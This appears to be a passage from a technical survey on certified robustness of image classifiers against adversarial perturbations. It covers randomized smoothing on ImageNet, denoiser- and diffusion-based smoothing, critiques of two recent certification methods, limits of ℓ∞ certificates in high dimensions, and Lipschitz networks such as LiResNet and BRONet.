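The base classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the network family that He and colleagues introduced. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate copy for each noise level on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs does not necessarily recognise noisy ones. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes a colour value by 128 grey levels. Its ℓ2 size on a 224×224 image is about 194, more than 100 times the largest radius that the procedure can certify at this noise level.

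They certified 500 images from the ImageNet test set. The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap on the certified radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. They do not show that attacks succeed at those radii. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, but that radius is above the cap, and the detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.

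More noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but hides more of the image. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 23 points. Users therefore have to choose the noise level for a particular radius. With only 500 test images, each figure has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the difference between 49% and 46% at radius 0.5 could be due to chance.

Smoothing's improvement over PixelDP is much larger than that margin. PixelDP certified 40% of images at radius 0.2, while smoothing certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. The base networks and training differed, but much of the gain comes from the theorem. With noise of σ = 0.25, PixelDP's privacy argument cannot certify any radius above 0.14, so it would have certified none of that 49% at radius 0.5.

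Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change about 16,000 of the 150,528 colour values, or 11%, by one grey level each. In the ℓ∞ norm, this radius guarantees robustness only to changes of up to a third of a grey level per value. The smoothing results therefore cannot replace the ℓ∞ certificates on 64×64 images, although they are far stronger in the ℓ2 norm.

### Why network size does not matter

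The theorem holds for any function f, whatever its weights, layers or activation functions, so the same proof applies to networks of any size. A larger network only makes each of the 100,000 runs slower. The number of classes is no obstacle either, because the other 999 classes together get at most 1 − p of the votes.

An interval bound, by contrast, gets looser with every layer, and training has to sacrifice some accuracy to compensate. To test this difference, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with Wong and colleagues' linear-relaxation method on CIFAR-10. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest ℓ2 radii when both methods used the same small ResNet, and at every radius when smoothing used a 110-layer network. Cohen and colleagues think smoothing did well with the small network because Wong and colleagues' training pushes many of the weights to zero, while smoothing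 doesn't restrict the base network in this way.

This comparison slightly favours smoothing, because its certificates have a 0.1% chance of error per image, while Wong and colleagues' are deterministic. That difference is too small to explain a clear lead.

A network is suitable for smoothing if it classifies noisy images accurately. Training a network to do this is an ordinary supervised learning problem, so better architectures and training methods can directly improve the certificates. The proof applies to networks of any size, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger network will score higher.

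### The cost of voting

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. They tested only 500 images, which took about 15 hours for each noise level, because all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. The classifier counts the votes on fewer noisy copies and abstains if the top class's lead over the second could be due to chance. For example, suppose one class gets 60 votes and another gets 30. If the two were equally likely, a lead this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. That is above the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues allowed, so the classifier would abstain.

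The table shows how the number of copies affected predictions on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The smaller sample reduced accuracy by only four points, because most of the abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway. But 100 runs per image may still be too much computation for a service that classifies millions of photographs.

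Attackers could also exploit abstention. Within the certified radius they cannot make another class win the full vote, but they may be able to bring the top two classes close to a tie. A classifier that votes on a limited number of noisy copies will then abstain often. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

### The certificate covers the vote

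A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that the base network f predicts most often under noise, and gives no guarantee for f itself. An image can have a certified radius of 1 even if a change of one grey level fools f, because g depends on f's predictions over the whole noise distribution, in which any single point has zero weight. A developer who certifies g but deploys f alone to save time has no certificate for the deployed system.

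The deployed vote is also only an estimate of g. The theorem concerns the share of votes over all possible noise, but a real system uses a finite sample, so each prediction has a small chance of being the wrong class. Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can improve the odds against PixelDP by submitting the same image many times or by gaining control of the random number generator.

Smoothing works with any architecture, but that alone doesn't make an existing network certifiable. The ResNet-50 classifiers needed training on noisy images, and PixelDP needed an autoencoder and further training of Inception. Later researchers tried to avoid retraining by removing the noise before the image reaches the network.

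### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training method would raise certified accuracy, since theirs added noise to the images but did not aim for a large certified radius. Salman and colleagues raised it with SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training and leaves the certification procedure unchanged.

The attack needs a gradient, which a vote count does not provide, so they attacked the average of the network's class probabilities instead. If F_y is the probability that the network gives the true class, the attacker looks for an image x′ within the allowed ℓ2 distance that maximises

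−log( average over η of F_y(x′ + η) ).

The averaging has to come before the logarithm. Suppose an attacker can choose between two altered images and tests each with two noise draws. The network assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 and then 0.0001 on the first image, and 0.3 both times on the second.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the true class | 0.45 | 0.30 |
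| Logarithm after averaging | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Average of the logarithms | 4.66 | 1.20 |

The second image does more damage to the smoothed classifier because the average probability of the true class is lower. An attack that averaged the logarithms of the probabilities would instead favour the first image, because a single noise draw gives the true class a very low probability. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of this kind and found it ineffective.

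During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the average from one to eight noise draws and reused the same draws at every step of the attack. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the attacked image. Each extra draw requires another run of the network at every attack step, so training is considerably slower than with noise alone. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, which protects it against attacks on single images, gave noticeably lower certified accuracies after smoothing.

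On ImageNet they used the same ResNet-50 architecture and number of training passes as Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy rose at all three radii below.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| 3.5 | 9% | 17% |

Each figure is for the best classifier at that radius, so no single network achieved all three results in a column. Choosing the best of several networks also inflates the scores a little, and Salman and colleagues had more settings to vary, including the attack's size and number of steps. This selection effect is unlikely to explain the near doubling at radius 3.5. The architecture and the theorem were the same, so the gain came from a base network whose predictions agreed more often under noise.

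## Smoothing with pretrained denoisers, and its limit in high dimensions

Smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images. A developer can train one, or can instead remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier f unchanged and placed a second network in front of it, a denoiser D. The smoothed classifier is

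g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(D(x + η)) = c),

where η is the usual Gaussian noise. The denoiser and the classifier together act as the base classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies without a new proof. A poor denoiser lowers certified accuracy but cannot make a certificate false.

Earlier defences used denoisers to remove adversarial perturbations, but stronger attacks soon broke these defences. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added.

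Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two losses. The first is the average squared difference between the denoised image and the clean image. A denoiser can do well on this loss and still blur the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog, so the second, the stability loss, penalises differences between the classifier's predictions on the denoised and clean images. On ImageNet they trained with the first loss and then fine-tuned with the second. They had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level.

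The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which users of a commercial service cannot obtain. Salman and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser using ordinary ResNets as stand-ins, and found that it also worked for other classifiers. They applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

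| ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, stand-in classifiers | Denoiser, full access | Network trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Access to the classifier's gradients added only about two points. Training the network on noise still worked far better, and Salman and colleagues regarded its performance as an upper limit for their approach.

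### A diffusion model as the denoiser

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. They did not train any models for the ImageNet experiment.

A diffusion model expects a particular mixture of image and noise. At timestep t, its training images have the form

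√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and α_t falls as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise instead. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the right share of the image, and the noise also matches if α_t σ² = 1 − α_t, or

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t.

The procedure looks up the timestep whose noise level matches the smoothing noise. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale has standard deviation 1 on the model's scale. The matching timestep has α_t = 0.5, and the model receives 0.71 times the image plus noise of standard deviation 0.71. One diffusion model covers every noise level because changing σ only changes the timestep.

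Each vote then takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.

Image generators normally repeat the denoising step hundreds of times. Each step estimates the clean image, then mixes the estimate with fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy image for the next step. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first estimate, which takes far less computation. Standard classifiers were also more accurate on these estimates than on images from repeated denoising. They argue that the first pass already has all the available information about the original, and that fresh noise can only destroy some of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also describes errors that accumulate over repeated steps and leave the result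 substantially different from the clean image.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. They certified 1,000 random images using 10,000 noisy copies of each, at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and reported the best result at each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier result they list |
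|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues say that at radii up to 2 they outperformed networks trained for smoothing, but their table supports this only at 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 and 2, DRT, a method for training ensembles, was about a percentage point ahead, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 images. At radius 3, DRT was clearly better.

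Part of the deficit at radius 3 may come from using fewer noisy copies. With σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, a certificate at that radius allows at most three votes for other classes. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, it allows about 100, which is more than three times as large a share of the votes.

The comparison also favours the diffusion method because its models had extra training data and most earlier methods used much smaller networks. The jump from 33% to 71.1% at radius 0.5 reflects a better classifier as well as a better denoiser. Some of the gain is probably due to the denoiser, since Lee's earlier attempt with a diffusion model, in 2021, reached only 41%. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models available to Lee were not yet good enough.

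Certification is slow because every vote requires running two large networks. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor with batches of 32. Certifying one photograph takes about eight minutes if that figure is for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is for each noisy copy.

### ImageNet results from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers report high certified accuracy with the usual 100,000 samples and a 0.1% allowance for error. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) adds different amounts of noise to different pixels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the network on noisy images. The table compares their certified accuracies on full-size ImageNet with two ordinary smoothing results.

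| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric noise (Hong and colleagues) | 65% | 62% | 58% | 50% | 43% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing (Lin and colleagues) | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | not given | not given |
| Noise training, ordinary smoothing (run by Lin and colleagues) | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | not given | not given |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

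Hong and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 500 images, while Lin and colleagues used a vision transformer and a single noise level of 0.5. In their comparison, Hong and colleagues list diffusion denoising at 41% certified accuracy for radius 0.5 and 30% for radius 1. These figures are far below those Carlini and colleagues published, and the comparison gives no explanation for the difference.

The figures for asymmetric noise assume that the system knows the unaltered image, and those for Laplace-bridged smoothing rely on an approximation of the vote, so neither of these new results is an ordinary smoothing certificate.

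Other recent work changes the training instead. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) derive a generalization bound that holds within a certified radius, for two-class networks with noise on both the inputs and the weights. The bound and the radius both depend on how much each layer can stretch its input, so they train with noise and add a penalty on this stretching, which takes little extra compute.

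### Asymmetric noise

In ordinary smoothing, every colour value receives noise of the same standard deviation σ. Hong and colleagues multiply this by a separate factor s_i for each value i and may also add an offset μ_i. The certificate then covers every perturbation δ with

√( Σ (δ_i / s_i)² ) ≤ R,

where R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is the ordinary radius. To see why, divide each colour value by its s_i. The noise then has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the ordinary theorem gives a ball of radius R. Undoing the division stretches the ball into an ellipsoid that extends s_i·R in direction i. The offsets cancel because they shift the original and the altered image equally.

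Suppose an image has only two values, with s₁ = 0.5, s₂ = 2 and R = 1. The certified region is an ellipse that extends 0.5 from its center along the first value and 2 along the second. It has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but an attacker can leave it by changing only the first value by just over 0.5. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is therefore the smallest factor times R, which is 0.5 here.

Hong and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the factors times R, which reflects the volume of the region. This measure is never smaller than the ℓ2 radius, and using it would raise their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 62% to 66%. The table above uses the ℓ2 radius because the geometric mean does not guarantee safety against all perturbations of that size.

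The ellipsoid theorem is sound when the factors and offsets are the same for every image. Hong and colleagues tried two such versions, one with a fixed pattern that puts less noise in the centre of the image and one that learns a single set of factors for the whole dataset. Both improved the volume measure much more than they improved the ℓ2 radius, and the fixed pattern lowered certified accuracy measured by radius on CIFAR-10.

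The high figures come from a third version, in which a small network computes the factors and offsets separately for each image. The theorem requires these to be the same for the original image and every altered version of it. Hong and colleagues compute them from the clean image and keep them fixed during certification, so the certificate is valid for a classifier with those particular factors and offsets. But a deployed system receives only the altered image, so it would compute different factors and offsets and therefore apply a different classifier.

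This gap is serious because the offsets can encode the image's class. Suppose the small network recognises the clean photograph and adds a pattern that stands for its class, changing each colour value by 0.1. On a 224×224 image, this pattern has an ℓ2 norm of 39, while noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1 in any single direction. The main classifier could detect the pattern in almost every noisy copy, so the vote would be unanimous and the radius as large as the sample size allows. An attacker could still cause a misclassification by changing the photograph slightly so that the small network adds the wrong pattern.

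Hong and colleagues' network may not behave this way, but the certificate cannot rule it out. One result suggests that offsets matter a great deal. In their main experiments, σ is 1 and no factor can exceed 1. If the same settings apply on ImageNet, a radius of 3.5 requires every factor to be above 0.9, so the noise is nearly uniform. Yet they certify 38% of images at that radius, compared with 9% for Cohen and colleagues' uniform noise. Hong and colleagues also observe that the small network produces large offsets to compensate for heavy noise.

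Hong and colleagues know that computing settings from the input can undermine a certificate. Earlier methods of this kind stored the settings of images they had already certified, which lowered performance but kept the guarantee valid. Hong and colleagues present removing this memory as an advantage, but without it their certificate does not cover a system that recomputes the settings for each image it receives.

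### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues try to remove two drawbacks of smoothing, the need for training on noisy images and the many runs of the network. They estimate the vote in four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image x, and compute the values φ(x) in its last hidden layer and their rates of change J with respect to the pixels.
2. Assume that noise η changes those values linearly, to φ(x) + Jη. The logits then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, which also includes a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
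3. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion is known as the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and put a lower confidence limit on that share into the usual formula σΦ⁻¹(p).

Drawing a list takes almost no time compared with running the network. Lin and colleagues report 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, versus 123.5 for ordinary smoothing. For a small CIFAR-10 network on a Raspberry Pi 4, the time fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a 494-fold speed-up. They say the method preserves smoothing's formal guarantee.

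It does not, because the radius rests on an approximation. The confidence limit in step 4 covers only the random error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network's answers under noise. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Laplace bridge when the logits vary little, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, and the certification procedure does not account for this error. They give no error bound for the linear step, which they justify only for small noise, and σ = 0.5 is large.

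The linear step alone can produce a false certificate. For example, a classifier with one input t might have a margin of 1 − 25t², which is positive only between −0.2 and 0.2. The slope is zero at t = 0, so the linear model predicts that noise has no effect and the true class gets every vote. With σ = 0.5, the true class actually gets 31% of the votes.

Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that errors of this kind are common. Ordinary smoothing of an ImageNet network trained without noise certified 0.4% of images at radius 0, meaning that the correct class almost never won a clear majority. Laplace-bridged smoothing, also on a network trained without noise, certified 67.0%. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they used the same network for both. If they did, the new method certified a majority for the correct class on about two-thirds of the images where the network itself didn't produce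 a clear one.

The effect of training with noise is another reason to doubt Laplace-bridged smoothing. Such training makes a network's actual answers under noise agree more often, and it raised ordinary smoothing from 0.4% to 56.5%. With Laplace-bridged smoothing, however, it slightly lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues attribute this to logits that no longer suit the approximation, which implies that the method does not reliably reflect the network's actual vote under noise.

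The smoothing theorem wouldn't apply if the approximation itself were used as the classifier, because the theorem requires one fixed function that receives all the noisy images, and the linear model is different at every x.

The estimate might still help to choose which images to certify properly. Certification can also be made faster without losing the guarantee. A 2024 method by Voráček, included in Lin and colleagues' comparison, still samples the real network but uses the samples more efficiently. On a noise-trained ImageNet network, it took 24.9 seconds instead of 123.5, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

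### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

All these ImageNet radii are in the ℓ2 norm. For an ℓp norm with p above 2, a smoothing certificate gets weaker as the number of colour values d grows. An ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓp radius of

r / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For a 224×224 image, the divisor is 7.3 for p = 3, 19.7 for p = 4 and √d, or 388, for the ℓ∞ norm. Replacing Gaussian noise with noise designed for the ℓ∞ norm cannot avoid this loss in general, as a short argument shows.

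Suppose the attacker may change each of the d values by ε, and let τ be the root-mean-square size of the noise per value. For a pattern of signs s_i, each +1 or −1, and a noise vector η, let S = Σ s_i η_i. Averaged over all sign patterns, the mean of S² is dτ², even if the noise in different pixels is correlated. At least one pattern therefore has a mean of S² no larger than dτ², so for that pattern S is typically no larger than τ√d. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its sign, S increases by dε.

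A classifier can now answer A when S is below dε/2 and B otherwise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of B votes on the original image and the share of A votes on the altered one add up to at most

4τ² / (dε²).

If τ is a tenth of ε√d, this is 4%. Class A then gets at least 96% of the votes on the original image and at most 4% on the altered one, so no method that uses only the vote could certify the original at radius ε. The noise must therefore grow in proportion to ε√d.

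In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers every p above 2 and applies to 99% of the individual pixels. If the top class leads the runner-up by a vote share of γ, the average squared noise in each of those pixels must be at least proportional to

d^(1 − 2/p) · ε² · (1 − γ)/γ².

For the ℓ∞ norm, this again means noise proportional to ε√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel, and finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d.

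At a fixed noise level, the certified ℓ∞ radius can shrink as d grows even when d does not appear in its formula. Hong and colleagues list a distribution from work by Greg Yang and colleagues in 2020, with density proportional to exp(−‖η‖∞/λ) and a certified ℓ∞ radius of λ·log(1/(2(1 − p))). The noise it adds to each pixel has a standard deviation of about λd/√3. If that standard deviation is 1 and 99% of the votes agree, the radius on a full-size image is about 0.01 grey levels, compared with 1.5 for Gaussian noise of the same strength.

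These results assume that the certificate uses only the vote and must hold for every possible base classifier. They don't apply to methods that also use the network's weights, such as interval bounds. The limit doesn't affect ℓ2 certificates, since d^(1 − 2/p) equals 1 when p is 2.

### Whether larger images make up for it

Larger images do tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels can be averaged. Multiplying the side length by k allows at most k times the noise, and so at most k times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which is also k times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius at best stays the same.

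This best case requires the extra pixels to be redundant. If the classifier needs the fine detail, the noise cannot grow in proportion and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks.

Carlini and colleagues' results on two datasets suggest that real photographs lie in between. The researchers used the same procedure on CIFAR-10, with smaller models and no fine-tuning.

| Perturbation size | CIFAR-10 (32×32) | ImageNet (224×224) |
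|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| ℓ2 radius 1.0 | 32.1% | 54.3% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 1.15 grey levels | 76.7% | between 29.5% and 38.1% |

In the ℓ2 norm, certified accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. This fits the claim that larger images tolerate more noise. After conversion to the ℓ∞ norm, certified accuracy is much higher on CIFAR-10. Some of that gap exists because ImageNet is harder, but the BEiT classifier's clean accuracy was only nine points below the CIFAR-10 classifier's. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the noise, since covering 1.15 grey levels takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 on ImageNet but only 0.25 on CIFAR-10.

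Smoothing is still competitive at small ℓ∞ radii. On a full-size image, an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.52 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255, so the 29.5% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reported at ℓ2 radius 2 also holds at ℓ∞ radius 1/255. This is more than twice the 14.12% certified accuracy of the best interval-trained network on 64×64 images, although the smoothing certificates are probabilistic and the smoothed models are far larger.

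At 4/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 6.1. Certifying that radius would take noise of σ = 1.6, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label. Noise of σ = 1 already reduced the clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier from 88.6% to 60.0%.

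## Lipschitz networks at full resolution

A Lipschitz network can deterministically certify its prediction on a full-size image in a single run, without sampling. Its layers limit how much a change in the image can change the logits, so if the top logit exceeds the others by a large enough margin, no perturbation within a given ℓ2 radius can change the prediction.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

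Suppose the function f from images to logits has Lipschitz constant L, so that for any two images

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

An attacker who wants to close the gap between the true class and a rival does best to lower one logit and raise the other by the same amount. If the logits as a whole move by a distance D, each of these two can then move by D/√2, which closes the gap by √2·D. A perturbation of size ε therefore reduces the margin by at most √2·L·ε, and the prediction holds within the radius

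margin / (√2 · L).

For example, if L = 1 and the two highest logits are 1.3 and 1.0, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.21. The prediction is certified at radius 36/255 (0.141), which requires a margin of 0.20, but not at radius 1, which requires a margin of 1.41.

Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LiST* about temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant to make its confidence more accurate. Most designers fix L at 1 and train for large margins. Chiron and colleagues instead adjust L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy, but they tested this only on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet.

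Using the weights of the last layer in the bound can give a larger certified radius. If w_i is the weight vector for class i, and everything before the last layer has Lipschitz constant K, then a perturbation of size ε changes the gap z_y − z_i by at most ‖w_y − w_i‖·K·ε. For weight vectors of length 1, the distance ‖w_y − w_i‖ is √2 if they are perpendicular and 1 if the angle between them is 60 degrees. The same gap certifies a radius 41% larger in the second case, although similar weight vectors tend to produce a smaller gap.

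The Lipschitz constants hold for every image, so the verifier computes them only once. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports certifying all 50,000 validation images in under a minute.

### Why orthogonal layers help

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. The bound can be far higher than the network's exact constant.

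Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Multiplying the constants of ten such pairs gives a bound of about a million. This bound is tight only if every layer stretches the same change in the input as much as it can, which is unlikely in an ordinary network.

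An orthogonal layer avoids this mismatch because it preserves the length of every vector. Its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. The Lipschitz constant of any stack of these layers is exactly 1, which is also the value of the product bound.

The activation function should also preserve the length of small changes. A ReLU never enlarges a change, but it erases small changes to units with negative inputs. Lipschitz networks often use MinMax instead. It sorts the units in pairs, so that (3, 5) becomes (5, 3), which preserves the length of a small change.

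The certified bounds still somewhat understate robustness, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to shrink some changes, and a perturbation that lowers the margin quickly at first may do so more slowly further from the image. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. At radius 36/255, they certified 29.2% of images, and 36.3% withstood the attacks. At 108/255, the figures were 12.3% and 27.5%. Part of the gap may be due to adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

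### LiResNet

Most modern image classifiers use residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. The block reaches this bound only if g lengthens a change in x by the full factor K and leaves its direction the same. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a block with K = 1 might typically lengthen a change by √2 instead of 2. Over 12 blocks, the change would grow by a factor of 64, while the bound is 4,096.

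*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced LiResNet, which replaces the residual branch g with a single convolution and moves the activation function outside the block. The sum x + Conv(x) is then itself a convolution, so the verifier can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly instead of adding two bounds. With 18 blocks on CIFAR-100 at radius 36/255, LiResNet reached 38.0% certified accuracy, compared with 33.6% for a conventional residual network. A plain convolutional network of the same depth failed to train.

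Instead of using orthogonal layers, LiResNet includes the Lipschitz constants in its training loss, which pushes the network to keep them small relative to its margins. An earlier loss of this kind penalised only the closest rival class. This works less well when there are many classes, because the closest rival changes more often and training against one rival could undo progress against another. Over the first 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

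The new loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), penalises all rival classes at once. Before computing the cross-entropy, it raises each rival's logit z_i by its gap to the true logit, z_y − z_i, limited to the range from 0 to ε·K_i, where K_i is the Lipschitz constant of that gap.

| Rival's logit | Logit used in the loss | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | certified against this rival |
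| 0.9 | 1.0 | correct but not certified |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | misclassified |

The loss thus trains the network to classify an image correctly before training it for robustness. Compared with the earlier loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by at least 1.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has 20 times as many classes.

On full-size ImageNet, LiResNet cuts each photograph into a 16×16 grid of patches and passes them through 12 blocks. It reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, which allows an attacker to change 1,296 of the 150,528 colour values by one grey level each. Its developers claimed the first deterministic guarantee on ImageNet. The claim holds for certified accuracy on full-size photographs, but Gowal and colleagues had obtained deterministic certificates on 64×64 images five years earlier.

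Large numbers of classes remained a problem. The LiResNet team trained networks for radius 1 on random subsets of ImageNet. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered these networks' clean and certified accuracy by about 30%, but lowered an ordinary LiResNet's accuracy by only 10%.

### BRONet

BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, uses layers that are orthogonal by construction. Training adjusts a matrix V that can take almost any values, and the layer's weights are

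W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses the part of its input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves length. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), and both have length √10. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V would reverse every input and leave nothing to learn. A single layer can represent only such reflections, but a stack of layers can represent many more orthogonal matrices.

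Making the small kernel orthogonal is not enough to make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. They apply the formula to each matrix and transform the result back.

Earlier orthogonal layers needed much more computation. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports that several of them did not easily fit into memory with 224×224 images. LOT, one of the strongest, finds its weights by repeated approximation. In a small network on Tiny ImageNet, BRONet's layers trained in about a third of the time of LOT's, and LOT ran out of memory in a wider network.

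Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. They argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot give every image a large margin, so training should stop spending effort on images that already have one. Their logit annealing loss first subtracts 2 from the true logit, to demand a margin, and divides all logits by 0.75. If p is the resulting probability of the true class, the loss is

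−0.75 · (1 − p)⁵ · log p.

The loss is 1.02 at p = 0.1, 0.016 at p = 0.5, and less than a millionth at p = 0.9. Without the factor (1 − p)⁵, the three values would be 1.73, 0.52 and 0.08, so images with large margins would still influence training.

Lai and colleagues separated the effects of the changes on ImageNet by starting from their own retrained LiResNet and adding one change at a time.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
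|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, retrained | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| with the new loss | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| and simpler pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| and orthogonal layers (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

At 36/255, the loss added 1.3 points of certified accuracy and the orthogonal layers added half a point. On ImageNet, BRONet's first seven layers are LiResNet-style rather than orthogonal, because Lai and colleagues found that this flexibility helped.

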